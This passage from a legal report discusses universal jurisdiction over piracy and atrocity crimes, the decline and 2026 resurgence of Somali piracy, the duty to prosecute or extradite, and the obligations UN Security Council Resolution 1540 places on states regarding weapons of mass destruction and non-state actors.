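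### Whether the jurisdiction was ever universal

Scholars disagree about what this record means for the law. Kontorovich regards universal jurisdiction over piracy as a real rule that states use for national purposes. In earlier centuries, pirates hid their identities, and prosecutors often struggled to prove the nationality of a ship or its victims. Universal jurisdiction let a state that probably had a connection to the crime prosecute without proving that connection.

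Today the difficulty is more often that shipowners register their vessels in a foreign country, under a flag of convenience. If pirates attack, the owner's government may have no formal link to the crime, even though one of its companies has lost a ship. Universal jurisdiction lets that government prosecute anyway. Kontorovich finds that in almost all the Somali cases where a court relied on universal jurisdiction, the prosecuting state had some direct interest.

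Garrod thinks the rule itself contains this limit. In Garrod's terms, states have always had "no proof of a nexus jurisdiction". This means that a state needs a close connection to the case, such as harm to its ships, nationals or trade, but does not have to prove that connection, because pirates are private people acting on the high seas. It would have to prove one for a crime on another state's territory. On this view, universal jurisdiction in the full sense does not exist in customary law, for piracy or anything else. Garrod blames scholars for the mistake and argues that courts, governments and the UN relied on them. The Security Council first described piracy as subject to universal jurisdiction in 2011, in Resolution 1976.

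Garrod has some historical support. Rubin's handful of cases is weak evidence for a supposedly ancient custom, and the historian Lauren Benton has written of the "myth of universal jurisdiction". The legal scholar Douglas Guilfoyle and a few others have cautiously suggested that the wave of Somali trials supplied whatever practice was missing before.

Garrod and Kontorovich largely agree on the facts, and Garrod cites Kontorovich's article as a sign that the argument is gaining support. They disagree about cases such as an attack by Somalis on a Panamanian ship with no Japanese crew, cargo or owner, where Kontorovich would allow Japan to try the pirates and Garrod would not. Kontorovich has the stronger legal argument. The Law of the Sea Convention gives every state the power to try pirates and does not mention a connection to the attack. A government that declines to hold an expensive trial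 has not accepted that the trial would be illegal. Garrod also has to count the interests of a state's treaty partners as a connection to explain the paid trials, which stretches the idea a long way.

Others care less about the doctrine and see the number of trials as a success. *The Penalties for Piracy* (Kontorovich 2012) called Somali piracy perhaps the busiest area of international criminal law in national courts. More than 1,000 prosecutions in ten years is a remarkable total for a crime that had almost disappeared from the courts, and Kenya and Seychelles could take cases more easily because they didn't have to prove a link between the pirates' crimes and the prosecuting state. But getting the cases there took money and agreements, and states had been free to prosecute pirates for centuries without bringing nearly this many cases.

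### What reduced Somali piracy

Pirates off Somalia carried out more than 200 attacks a year between 2009 and 2011, according to MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026). Digital Journal reported at the time that there were none in the first nine months of 2016. Naval patrols, armed guards, onboard precautions and trials all expanded in the years between, so it is very hard to say how much each contributed to the decline.

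Most of the explanations come from the shipping industry. The main source of figures is the International Maritime Bureau (IMB), a branch of the International Chamber of Commerce that runs a 24-hour centre for reporting attacks. During the decline, its director gave most of the credit to foreign navies and better security on board, according to Shephard Media's *IMB warns of complacency over piracy*. The bureau took the same view in January 2026, when ICC's *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025* (2026) attributed the lack of a wider Somali resurgence to the navies' deterrent effect, with help from physical defences on ships and the industry's safety guidelines. These are informed opinions, but the bureau speaks for businesses that want governments to keep sending warships.

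The shipping association BIMCO puts more weight on private armed guards. Its *Emboldened Somali pirates pose a growing threat* (2025) describes them as apparently instrumental in curbing the earlier wave of piracy. It also reports that in November 2025 suspicious skiffs approached a fishing vessel from Seychelles and turned away after its guards fired warning shots. One incident proves little, and the skiffs may have left to look for an easier target. If so, guards protect the ships that carry them but shift some of the danger to other ships.

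Ships can also take precautions such as barbed wire, water cannons and a citadel, a secure room where the crew can hide. A few days after the skiff incident, pirates boarded a Maltese-flagged tanker whose crew had shut themselves in the citadel. When a Spanish frigate arrived hours later, the pirates had gone and the crew were unharmed. The trade association Danish Shipping says vessels that follow the guidelines are generally much less vulnerable. That is plausible, but careful owners may also run faster ships or avoid the worst areas, and a simple comparison would not separate the effect of these choices from that of the guidelines.

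The case for trials rests mostly on reasoning, since no one has isolated their effect on piracy. BIMCO considers it essential that naval operations lead to prosecution, because criminal networks will otherwise keep trying to make money from piracy. Imprisoning several hundred pirates must also have removed some experienced people. But navies released so many pirates that the threat of trial was weak for much of the crisis.

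The Singapore Straits provide a better documented example of arrests working, although it involves local police and mostly minor robberies. Ships reported 80 incidents there in 2025. The IMB recorded a significant drop in the second half of that year, after the Indonesian marine police arrested two gangs in July. Incidents in the first quarter of 2026 fell to 8, from 31 a year before, according to ICC's *Lowest first-quarter maritime piracy and armed robbery figures since 1991* (2026). Other measures may have helped, since the IMB also credits cooperation among the authorities in the region. Still, the timing is consistent with the arrests having an effect, and Indonesia had the kind of direct stake that most states lack in Somali piracy.

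### The return of Somali piracy in 2026

Somali piracy has come back while piracy worldwide has fallen to its lowest level in more than three decades. The IMB's worldwide totals include armed robbery in territorial waters and are lower than those of the International Maritime Organization, which compiles its figures separately.

| Period | Incidents worldwide | Incidents involving Somali pirates |
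|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 116 | 8 |
| 2025 | 137 | 5 |
| January to September 2026 | 51 | 15 |

Much of the worldwide fall in incidents comes from the Singapore Straits, which accounted for 23 of the first quarter's drop of 29. The Somali attacks are few but far more serious. The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026) reports that Somali pirates carried out all eight hijackings recorded by September and took 94% of the 90 crew members held hostage worldwide. Even so, Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026) reports that the IMB considers the pirates' scale and range still far below what they were between 2008 and 2013.

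The hijackings clustered in spring. On 24 March pirates seized an Iranian fishing dhow 400 nautical miles east of Mogadishu. They took a tanker and a cargo ship in late April, and another tanker that was anchored off Yemen in early May. *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* (2026), a bulletin from EUNAVFOR, the European Union's naval force, records what had happened by mid-October to the cargo ship, these two tankers and two more tankers that pirates seized in summer. Police from Puntland, a semi-autonomous region of northern Somalia, appear in several of the cases.

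| Ship | Seized | Outcome by 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Honour 25* (tanker) | 21 April | Puntland police freed it on 29 September; five crew members died |
| *Sward* (cargo ship) | 26 April | Pirates left on 11 September |
| *Eureka* (tanker) | 2 May | Pirates ran it aground and left on 29 September |
| *Asana* (tanker) | 17 July | Still under pirate control |
| *Sibu 1* (tanker) | 20 August | Puntland police freed it on 25 September and arrested up to 21 suspects |

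The EU force reported arrests in only one of the five cases, and Somali police made them. Foreign navies had difficulty making arrests partly because pirates took captured ships into Somali territorial waters. In November 2025, EU forces had also tracked a pirate mother ship for several days until it entered those waters and the men on board escaped. BIMCO noted at the time that the transfer agreements were still in place and that governments could easily revive them, but the agreements are useful only once a navy has detained suspects.

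These ships also had little backing from powerful governments. In July, EUNAVFOR's *Update of the Ongoing Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* listed the *Honour 25* as flagged in Palau with a mostly Pakistani crew, and the *Sward* as flagged in Saint Kitts and Nevis with a mostly Syrian crew. The *Eureka* was registered in Togo. The *Sibu 1* had an Eritrean flag, a manager in the United Arab Emirates and a largely Indian crew, and was under American sanctions for allegedly carrying Iranian oil, as Faruk (2026) reported in *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack*. With interests divided among so many countries, it is not obvious which would want to pay for a trial.

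The resurgence most likely happened because navies were busy elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026) links the timing to two regional conflicts that had stretched naval forces. This supports the IMB's belief that patrols had been holding piracy down, and it is probably the best evidence for any of the suggested causes, because patrols weakened while the transfer agreements stayed in place. But it is a single episode, and the conflicts may have encouraged piracy in other ways.

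Navies continue to help ships with which they have no formal link. In April, EU forces pressured the pirates holding the Iranian dhow into abandoning it and going ashore. EUNAVFOR's *Atalanta Liberates Iranian-Flagged Vessel Hijacked off the Coast of Somalia* explains that the hostages' safety came first. That is a good reason to let pirates leave, but doing so also leaves them free to try again. India's navy freed another Iranian dhow on 2 November after a 48-hour operation, according to MarineLink's *Somali Pirates Hijack Iranian Dhow, Marking Fourth Off Somalia in 2026* (2026).

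At the end of November, six armed men boarded the *Marsa Virgo*, a container ship in the Gulf of Aden. The ship was Panamanian-flagged and Emirati-owned, according to ABC News' *Armed men hijack UAE-owned cargo ship off Somali coast heightening tensions* (2026). Schuler's *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* (2026) reports that within days the pirates abandoned the ship and the crew regained control.

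## Universal jurisdiction over other crimes and the duty to prosecute or extradite

For centuries, piracy was the only crime that any state could try without a connection to it. Britain tried to add the transatlantic slave trade in the mid-nineteenth century, but the trade gained that status only much later. After the Second World War, governments and courts began to claim universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide, torture and crimes against humanity (murder, enslavement and similar acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians). They often cited piracy as a precedent, although these crimes mostly happen on land and officials often commit them.

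### From pirates to war criminals

The best-known early case is Israel's trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961. Eichmann had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps before the state of Israel existed, so the ordinary bases of jurisdiction did not fit the case well. The court in Jerusalem relied partly on Israel's link with the Jewish people, but it also held that any state could try such crimes, as any state could try a pirate. Israel's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1962 and ruled that Eichmann's abduction from Argentina did not bar the trial. According to Kontorovich, the war crimes tribunals of the 1940s had already used the comparison with piracy, and later courts repeated it so often that they took it for granted.

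Kontorovich rejects the assumption behind the comparison, that states accepted universal jurisdiction over pirates because piracy was exceptionally wicked. If that were the reason, the same rule should cover genocide, which is plainly worse. He notes that people had regarded massacres and war crimes as worse than robbery at sea for centuries, yet the law gave other states no general right to try them. As late as 1965, the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of US foreign relations law, listed piracy as the only universal crime. War crimes and apartheid first appeared in the 1987 edition.

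This is convincing as history but less decisive for the law today, because states can create new rules through treaties and practice without an old precedent. Kontorovich also accepts that there may be other good arguments for universal jurisdiction over atrocities. The more important difference between piracy and atrocities is practical, since trying a pirate seldom offends another government. A state that tries a foreign general for torture is judging what another government did at home, and that government may retaliate.

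### Which officials have immunity

In October 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former military ruler, in a London clinic. Spain wanted to try him for torture and other crimes, mostly against Chileans in Chile. Pinochet claimed immunity as a former head of state. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by six votes to one that he had no immunity for torture committed after late 1988, by which time Britain, Chile and Spain had all joined the UN Convention against Torture. Several judges reasoned that the convention targets torture by officials, so it would make little sense if officials could escape prosecution by showing they had acted officially.

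The ruling left Spain with only a few of its charges, since most of the crimes dated from the 1970s. Britain released Pinochet on health grounds in 2000, and he never stood trial in Spain. The case established that a former ruler could face arrest abroad for torture.

Serving ministers have stronger protection. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Congo sued, and in *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002) the International Court of Justice ruled by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated his immunity by issuing the warrant, even though nobody had arrested him. The Court reasoned that a foreign minister has to travel and that the risk of arrest could prevent this. It found no exception to this immunity in customary law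 for war crimes or crimes against humanity.

The Court added that immunity does not remove criminal responsibility. A minister's own country can prosecute or waive the immunity, and some international courts can try a serving minister. After leaving office, a minister can also face trial abroad for acts committed before or after the term, or for private acts during it. The Belgian judge *ad hoc*, Christine Van den Wyngaert, objected that the Court did not say whether war crimes could count as private acts. If they cannot, a former foreign minister might escape trial abroad for the most serious crimes, which would be hard to reconcile with the Pinochet ruling.

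The Court did not decide whether Belgium had jurisdiction, because the Congo had dropped its challenge on that point. Several judges addressed the question separately and disagreed. The Court's president, Gilbert Guillaume, accepted universal jurisdiction only for piracy and for treaty crimes whose suspects are present in the prosecuting state. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal found no established practice of trying absent foreigners for crimes committed abroad, but also no rule against it, and concluded that the warrant was not unlawful on that ground.

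Pirates and hijackers who act privately have no official position that would give them immunity, so immunity limits universal jurisdiction mostly when the suspect acted for a state.

### The prosecute-or-extradite clause

The modern clause requiring states to prosecute or extradite comes from the Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft, which governments adopted in 1970 after a wave of hijackings. The 1984 Torture Convention contains a clause modeled on it. Both treaties set out a sequence of duties that begins before any suspect arrives.

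| Step | Hague hijacking convention | Torture Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Criminalise | Articles 1 and 2: make hijacking punishable by severe penalties | Article 4: make torture a crime, with penalties that reflect its gravity |
| Establish jurisdiction | Article 4: cover hijackings with certain links to the state, and any suspect who is present and whom the state does not extradite | Article 5: cover torture on the state's territory or by its nationals, and any suspect who is present and whom the state does not extradite |
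| Detain | Article 6: take the suspect into custody, or otherwise ensure presence, if the circumstances warrant it | Article 6: the same |
| Inquire | Article 6: immediately make a preliminary inquiry into the facts | Article 6: the same |
| Extradite or submit | Article 7: extradite the suspect or submit the case to prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever" | Article 7: extradite the suspect or submit the case to prosecutors |

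The second step makes universal jurisdiction compulsory when a torture suspect is on a party's territory and the party does not extradite him. The party must give its courts power over him even if he and his alleged victims are foreigners and the torture happened abroad. Under the last step, prosecutors must treat the case like any other serious crime, so they may drop it if the evidence is too weak.

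The torture convention applies only when a public official is involved or acquiesces, while the hijacking convention covers hijackers with no link to any government. The hijacking convention is therefore the closer model for a treaty on non-state actors. The prosecute-or-extradite clause in both conventions is written for a suspect whom police can find and hold, so it would be hard to apply to a software agent.

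The case of Hissène Habré tested the clause. Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, when his government allegedly tortured and killed opponents on a large scale. After his overthrow, Senegal gave him asylum. Victims filed a complaint there in 2000, but Senegal's courts held that they had no jurisdiction because parliament had never passed the law that Article 5 required. Belgium, where other victims had complained, requested his extradition in 2005. A court in Dakar refused to rule on the request because he had been a head of state, and Senegal referred the matter to the African Union, which told Senegal to try him itself. Senegal changed its laws in 2007 and its constitution in 2008, then said it could not afford a trial without foreign money.

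Belgium sued Senegal in 2009, and the International Court of Justice gave judgment in *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), usually known as *Belgium v Senegal*. By fourteen votes to two, the court found that Senegal had breached its duties to inquire and to submit the case to prosecutors. It unanimously ordered Senegal to submit the case without further delay if it did not extradite the suspect.

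Under the judgment, the clause requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to act even if no one requests extradition. Extraditing him releases the state from its duty to prosecute only if the receiving state has jurisdiction under the convention. The treaty sets no deadline, but the Court held that the state must act within a reasonable time, and it rejected lack of money, Senegal's own law and the referral to the African Union as excuses.

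The Court also held that each party owes the duty to all the others. Belgium could therefore sue as a party without showing that the crimes had harmed it. Judge Leonid Skotnikov thought this went too far, since the convention lets states opt out of both the Court's jurisdiction and some of the scrutiny by the UN Committee against Torture. His objection points to a real weakness, because a party can opt out of the Court's jurisdiction and still be bound by the duty, leaving other states unable to sue it there.

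The clause reduces the free-rider problem found in piracy law because it makes one identifiable state responsible. But it covers only the crimes in the treaty, and the Court held that Senegal's duty did not extend to torture committed before June 1987, when the convention took effect for Senegal. The Court did not rule on Belgium's claims under customary law. Judge Ronny Abraham, who would have considered them, found no customary duty to prosecute foreigners for war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity committed against other foreigners abroad.

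Senegal and the African Union then created a special court in Dakar, with funding from other governments. It sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016, sixteen years after the first complaint. The clause helped bring about the trial, but so did the victims' persistence, Belgium's lawsuit and the foreign funding.

### How often suspects reach trial

In *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction*, Langer (2011) tried to find every universal jurisdiction case since Eichmann's trial that involved war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide or torture. The search covered complaints by victims and organisations as well as cases that officials opened themselves. Langer found 1,051 possible defendants, 32 of whom had gone to trial by mid-2010.

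| Possible defendants | Complaints or official cases | Tried |
|---|---|---|
| Nazis and Nazi collaborators | 359 | 5 |
| Former Yugoslavs | 185 | 8 |
| Argentines | 121 | 1 |
| Rwandans | 87 | 11 |
| Americans | 55 | 0 |
| Chinese | 44 | 0 |
| Israelis | 44 | 0 |
| Afghans | 4 | 4 |
| All others | 152 | 3 |
| Total | 1,051 | 32 |

The 3% rate is the share of known complaints that led to trial, not the share of captured war criminals whom states tried. In some countries, almost anyone can file a complaint with little evidence against a person who has never been there. The true number of complaints is also higher, because many are confidential, whereas trials are much harder to miss. *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer and Eason, 2019) repeated the search and found 297 more complaints from before July 2010 but no further trials from that period.

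Langer attributes the pattern to the political consequences of a trial for the government that holds it. Human rights groups and some voters may reward a government for prosecuting, but the suspect's home state can respond with diplomatic or economic pressure. Governments therefore prefer to prosecute people whom no state will defend. Nazis, Rwandans and former Yugoslavs made up 24 of the 32 people tried. In five of the other eight cases, the home state did not protest. Two defendants, a Mauritanian and a Tunisian, came from states with little influence, and courts tried them in their absence. Only the trial of an Argentine in Spain went ahead over the objections of a moderately influential state.

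The absence of any American, Chinese or Israeli defendant among 143 complaints fits this explanation well. But 32 trials are a small sample, and in the 1990s many Rwandans and former Yugoslavs also fled to Europe, where police could find suspects and witnesses among them. Langer doubts that a suspect's presence explains the pattern, because states have left many suspects on their territory untried. Presence alone was therefore not enough for a trial, but it could still have made one much more likely.

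Under this theory, states should be willing to prosecute pirates, because hardly any government protects them. Langer explains the shortage of piracy trials by arguing that few voters care about them, so a government that prosecutes pirates avoids diplomatic trouble but gains little.

Trials have since become more frequent. Langer and Eason counted 8 completed trials between 1988 and 1997, 18 in the next decade and 34 between 2008 and 2017. They credit new laws that states passed when they joined the International Criminal Court, specialised police and prosecution units, and the arrival of refugees, including witnesses and suspects. Their figures for complaints are weaker evidence of growth. Complaints rose from 503 in the second decade to 815 in the third, but the later figure includes an estimate of 300 based on a single German investigation into crimes in Syria, and is only 515 without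 it.

In the most recent figures, the *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) by the Swiss organisation TRIAL International reports 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025. Kosovo, Peru, Poland and Türkiye took steps towards prosecuting such crimes for the first time. The total caseload is less certain. TRIAL International gives 86 cases in 20 countries, while a 2026 page with the same title by one of its partners, the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), gives 91.

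Both pages describe the figures as increasing year by year, but FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025) reported 95 cases in 16 countries for 2024, so the caseload fell slightly while the number of countries grew. These totals also can't be used to extend Langer's count, because the *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* includes cases based on the nationality of the suspect or victim and leaves out complaints that never led to a criminal investigation.

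### Selective targets and the denial of safe havens

The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned that universal jurisdiction could replace the tyranny of governments with that of judges. Belgium's law gave critics many examples. It let victims bring cases with no link to the country, and they did so against Israel's prime minister Ariel Sharon, Cuba's president Fidel Castro and the former Iranian president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, among others. In 2003 the United States threatened to block spending on NATO's new headquarters in Brussels, and Belgium narrowed the law that summer.

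Spain followed by restricting its law in 2009, after its judges had opened cases involving Israeli, Chinese and American officials. It restricted the law again in 2014, a few months after a Spanish court ordered the arrest of the former Chinese president Jiang Zemin over alleged crimes in Tibet. Langer attributes both retreats to the ability of victims and judges to push cases forward against the government's wishes, which left the government to deal with the diplomatic consequences. Germany avoided much of this trouble because its prosecutors may decline a case if the suspect is neither in the country nor expected there.

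Langer and Eason show that states continued to use universal jurisdiction after these retreats, which many lawyers thought would lead to its end. Complaints fell sharply in Belgium and Spain, but France and Germany remained active, and Argentina and several Scandinavian countries took on more cases.

The charge of bias against Africans is harder to assess. *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* (2026) reports that Africans were the defendants in 45.9% of universal jurisdiction trials between 1961 and 2017, and Europeans in 26.2%. Langer and Eason reply that most complaints concerned people from other continents, and that most of the Africans tried were already residents or citizens of the prosecuting state. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that European prosecutors seek out African suspects, but it does not address the complaint that officials of powerful countries are almost never tried.

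Langer distinguishes between a state that acts as a "global enforcer", pursuing the worst offenders wherever they are, and one that takes a "no safe haven" approach, only making sure that suspects cannot live undisturbed on its own territory. Recent practice mostly follows the "no safe haven" approach. Kontorovich finds that almost all recent convictions involved asylum seekers and other migrants in western Europe whom human rights law prevented governments from sending home. A government in that position must either try a suspected war criminal or let them live freely among its residents, who may include the victims.

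In Finland, for example, police detained a Russian man who had fought with a far-right armed group in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for his extradition, but Finland's Supreme Court refused because of prison conditions in Ukraine, so Finnish prosecutors took the case. His 2025 conviction for war crimes committed in 2014 was the first of its kind, according to The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* (2026).

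This approach causes fewer diplomatic disputes and gives the prosecuting state its own reason to pay for the trial. But as Langer and Eason acknowledge, migration largely determines who is tried. A low-ranking fighter who flees to Europe may go to prison while the commander who stays at home remains safe.

### A treaty on crimes against humanity

No worldwide treaty yet imposes a general duty to prosecute or extradite people suspected of crimes against humanity. For the most serious war crimes in conflicts between states, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 require each party to search for suspects as well as prosecute or extradite them. The Genocide Convention has no equivalent duty and relies on the courts of the state where the genocide took place or on an international tribunal.

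In 2019 the International Law Commission completed draft articles that would fill the gap. They closely follow the steps in the Torture Convention, but would also let a state meet its duty by surrendering the suspect to an international court. Their definition covers attacks that further the policy of a state or an organisation, so it can include those by armed groups as well as governments.

Progress toward a treaty on crimes against humanity has been slow, which Human Rights Watch's *Critical juncture for proposed crimes against humanity treaty* (2026) blames on years of obstruction by a small group of countries led by Russia. The Star's *Key UN committee adopts resolution paving the way for a first-ever treaty* (2024) reported that in November 2024 Russia withdrew amendments that had threatened the negotiations but dissociated itself from the consensus. The UN General Assembly then agreed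 to hold a treaty conference in 2028 and 2029.

Governments discussed the draft at a first preparatory session in January 2026 and had until 30 April to propose amendments. The next session will run from 12 to 15 April 2027, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Development of the crimes against humanity convention*. The draft would require states to prevent crimes against humanity as well as punish them. *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (Pezzano, 2026) examines proposals on the duty to prevent.

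## What Resolution 1540 orders every state to do

In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate and bound only the states that joined it. The Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) has twelve operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that set out what states are to do, and most of the duties are in three of them.

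### From the Khan network to a unanimous vote

Three treaties already dealt with these weapons: the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments had written them mainly to stop weapons spreading from one state to another. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, Ahlström considers them poorly suited to dealing with non-state actors. The possible exception is the chemical convention, which requires its parties to pass criminal laws against private acquisition and use.

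Terrorists had already used such weapons on a small scale. The Aum Shinrikyo sect attacked the Tokyo metro with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, and in autumn 2001 someone sent anthrax through the US mail. In the debate on the draft resolution, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Britain added that Osama bin Laden had called obtaining nuclear weapons a "duty" and that Al-Qaeda had trained recruits to use poisons.

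The other worry was private sellers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist known as the father of Pakistan's nuclear bomb, had been running a network that sold nuclear technology. Its customers included North Korea and Libya, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The network came to light in 2003, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a wider trend in the preceding years, in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers increasingly supplied states that wanted these weapons.

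President George W. Bush asked the UN Security Council for a resolution on 23 September 2003. His government took nearly three months to write a draft, another three to persuade the other permanent members, and one more to win over the rest of the Council, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) reports that the United States discussed early versions with Britain before involving China, France and Russia.

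On 22 April 2004 the Council held an open debate on the draft, which is unusual, and more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. Germany held the Council presidency that month, and American officials wanted a vote before Pakistan, the member with the most doubts, took over in May. The sponsors revised the text three times to meet objections.

| Who asked | What the sponsors changed |
|---|---|
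| China | Dropped the word "interdiction", meaning the interception of suspect shipments |
| Germany and many others | Added a reference to disarmament, but only in the preamble |
| Pakistan | Limited a call to strengthen arms control treaties to states that had joined them, and added the word "henceforth" so that the resolution would not apply to past events |
| Several states | Gave the monitoring committee up to two years instead of six months |

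Pakistan wanted the word "henceforth" largely to protect itself from further pressure over Khan. All fifteen members, including Pakistan, voted for the resolution on 28 April (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004).

### Who counts as a non-state actor

A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in carrying out activities that the resolution covers. Whether someone is a non-state actor therefore depends on whether a state has authorised the particular activity. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that the definition is wide enough to include ordinary companies. For example, a haulage firm that moves chemical weapons to a destruction plant is a non-state actor unless it has a government permit to move them.

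The same reasoning can apply to a state employee. Khan said he had acted alone. If so, he was a non-state actor when he made his sales, despite his official position. If his government had secretly approved the sales, the definition would be much harder to apply to him. South Africa complained in the debate that the draft ignored proliferation by states.

The definition applies whatever the actor's motive. The preamble mentions the terrorist groups on UN lists only as examples, so the definition also covers people who sell weapons for profit. It equally covers criminals who use AI. An AI agent with no owner, however, is not an individual, and it is doubtful whether it could count as an entity.

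### The paragraphs in order

Every UN member must do what the Council "decides" that states shall do, while "calls upon" and "invites" introduce recommendations. The first five paragraphs of the resolution begin with "decides", and the sponsors grouped them together at Pakistan's request. Paragraph 12 also begins with "decides", but it only keeps the subject on the Council's agenda.

| Paragraph | Content | Force |
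|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain, make, move or use the weapons or their means of delivery | Binding |
| 2 | Adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, or from attempting, assisting or financing them | Binding |
| 3(a) | Account for and secure the weapons, their means of delivery and related materials | Binding |
| 3(b) | Protect them physically | Binding |
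| 3(c) | Maintain border controls and law enforcement against trafficking and brokering | Binding |
| 3(d) | Control exports, transit, trans-shipment, re-export and end users, with penalties for violations | Binding |
| 4 | Sets up a committee and asks states for a first report within six months | Committee binding, reports recommended |
| 5 | Nothing in the resolution is to conflict with the three weapons treaties | Binding |
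| 6 | Develop lists of controlled items | Recommended |
| 7 | Help states that lack the laws, experience or money to comply | Recommended |
| 10 | Cooperate to prevent trafficking | Recommended |

Paragraph 1 covers what governments themselves do. Ahlström reads its phrase "any form of support" as including money and technology as well as finished weapons. Paragraph 2 covers people who need no government's help. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, draws the same distinction. Like the treaty against hijacking, paragraph 2 applies to these people through domestic law.

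The prohibition applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", but it covers other purposes too. A state whose only relevant law concerns terrorist groups has therefore not done enough, because a smuggler who works for money could escape it. The monitoring committee made this point in 2006. It also rejected several states' claim that their existing export control laws satisfied paragraph 2.

These laws must be "appropriate" and "effective". The Council gave no criteria for either term, and each state makes the initial judgement itself. "Appropriate" presumably lets a state fit its laws to its own legal system and circumstances, so a country with no chemical industry could have simpler rules than Germany. "Effective" suggests that the laws have to work in practice, so a statute that the police never enforce would probably fall short.

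Ahlström warns that this freedom may lead to large differences between states, and notes that no published drafting record exists to help settle what the terms mean. But the Stimson Center finds that model laws and examples of good practice have since given governments a shared understanding of them.

Paragraph 3 is the most demanding. It applies to everyone who handles the goods, including the state's own laboratories and armed forces. It also covers "related materials", meaning materials, equipment and technology that people could use to develop, make or use the weapons. Many of these are dual-use goods, which also have civilian purposes. South Africa warned that the controls might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Ahlström thinks the controls could seem totally unrealistic to many developing countries, which is why the invitation in paragraph 7 to offer assistance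 matters.

The resolution's definition of related materials refers to goods "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists", but the resolution does not list the goods or name the treaties and arrangements. South Africa's law relied on detailed lists, and its ambassador feared that without a common list, states would control different things. Pakistan objected that lists drawn up by closed groups of exporting countries could not automatically bind states outside those groups. In response, the Council only recommended, in paragraph 6, that states develop lists "when necessary".

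"Means of delivery" is defined more narrowly, as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver these weapons. Earlier drafts referred to systems *intended* for such use, which might have covered an ordinary drone that a terrorist planned to use this way. The final wording protects legitimate trade in drones but does not cover that case.

Paragraph 4 sets up a committee of all fifteen Council members. The Council did not give it power to punish anyone, and governments disagreed about its job. Pakistan expected it only to collect reports, while Britain hoped states would use it to compare experiences and find out where they needed help.

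Paragraph 5 reassured states that had joined the NPT or the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties, including its duty to carry out Council decisions, override its other treaty obligations. Without paragraph 5, a government might have argued that the resolution took priority over those treaties.

The United States wanted paragraph 10 to give states a Council mandate to seize weapons shipments at sea. In 2002 Spanish forces had boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the cargo went on to Yemen because there was no clear legal authority to seize it. The Council only asked states to take "cooperative action" consistent with existing international law. Carrying a weapon is not piracy, so a navy that suspects a foreign ship on the high seas still generally needs the flag state's consent to board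 it.

The resolution sets no penalty for a state that fails to comply. In paragraph 11, the UN Security Council says only that it intends to monitor implementation and take further decisions if necessary. Several governments had feared that Chapter VII might imply a right to use force, but Britain assured the Council that any enforcement would require a new decision. The resolution also omits the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council used to authorise force against pirates off Somalia.

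### A reactor vessel in transit

Suppose a German company sells a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel to a trading firm in a small port state. Chemical plants use such vessels to make many ordinary products, but someone could also use one to make nerve agent. The vessels are therefore on the control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods. The German authorities grant a licence because the trading firm has named a local pesticide factory as the user. But the firm is a front, and it plans to send the vessel to a third country, where a group wants to make chemical weapons.

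The port state has a criminal law against making, acquiring or transferring chemical weapons, and against knowingly helping anyone do so. It has no law on exports, transit or re-export.

The vessel arrives and spends a week in a free-trade zone, and the trading firm books space for it on another ship. A customs officer notices that the pesticide factory never collected it, but she has no power to demand a licence or ask who the new user is. She calls the police. The vessel is not a weapon, so the firm has committed a crime only if it knows what the buyer intends. The firm produces an invoice from a second factory, the police have no evidence to disprove it, and the ship leaves with the vessel on board.

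| Duty | Position of the port state | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No support (paragraph 1) | The government gave the group no help | No |
| Prohibition (paragraph 2) | The law exists and covers assistance, but the police could not prove knowledge | Probably not |
| Border controls (paragraph 3(c)) | Customs officers cannot hold suspect goods | Probably |
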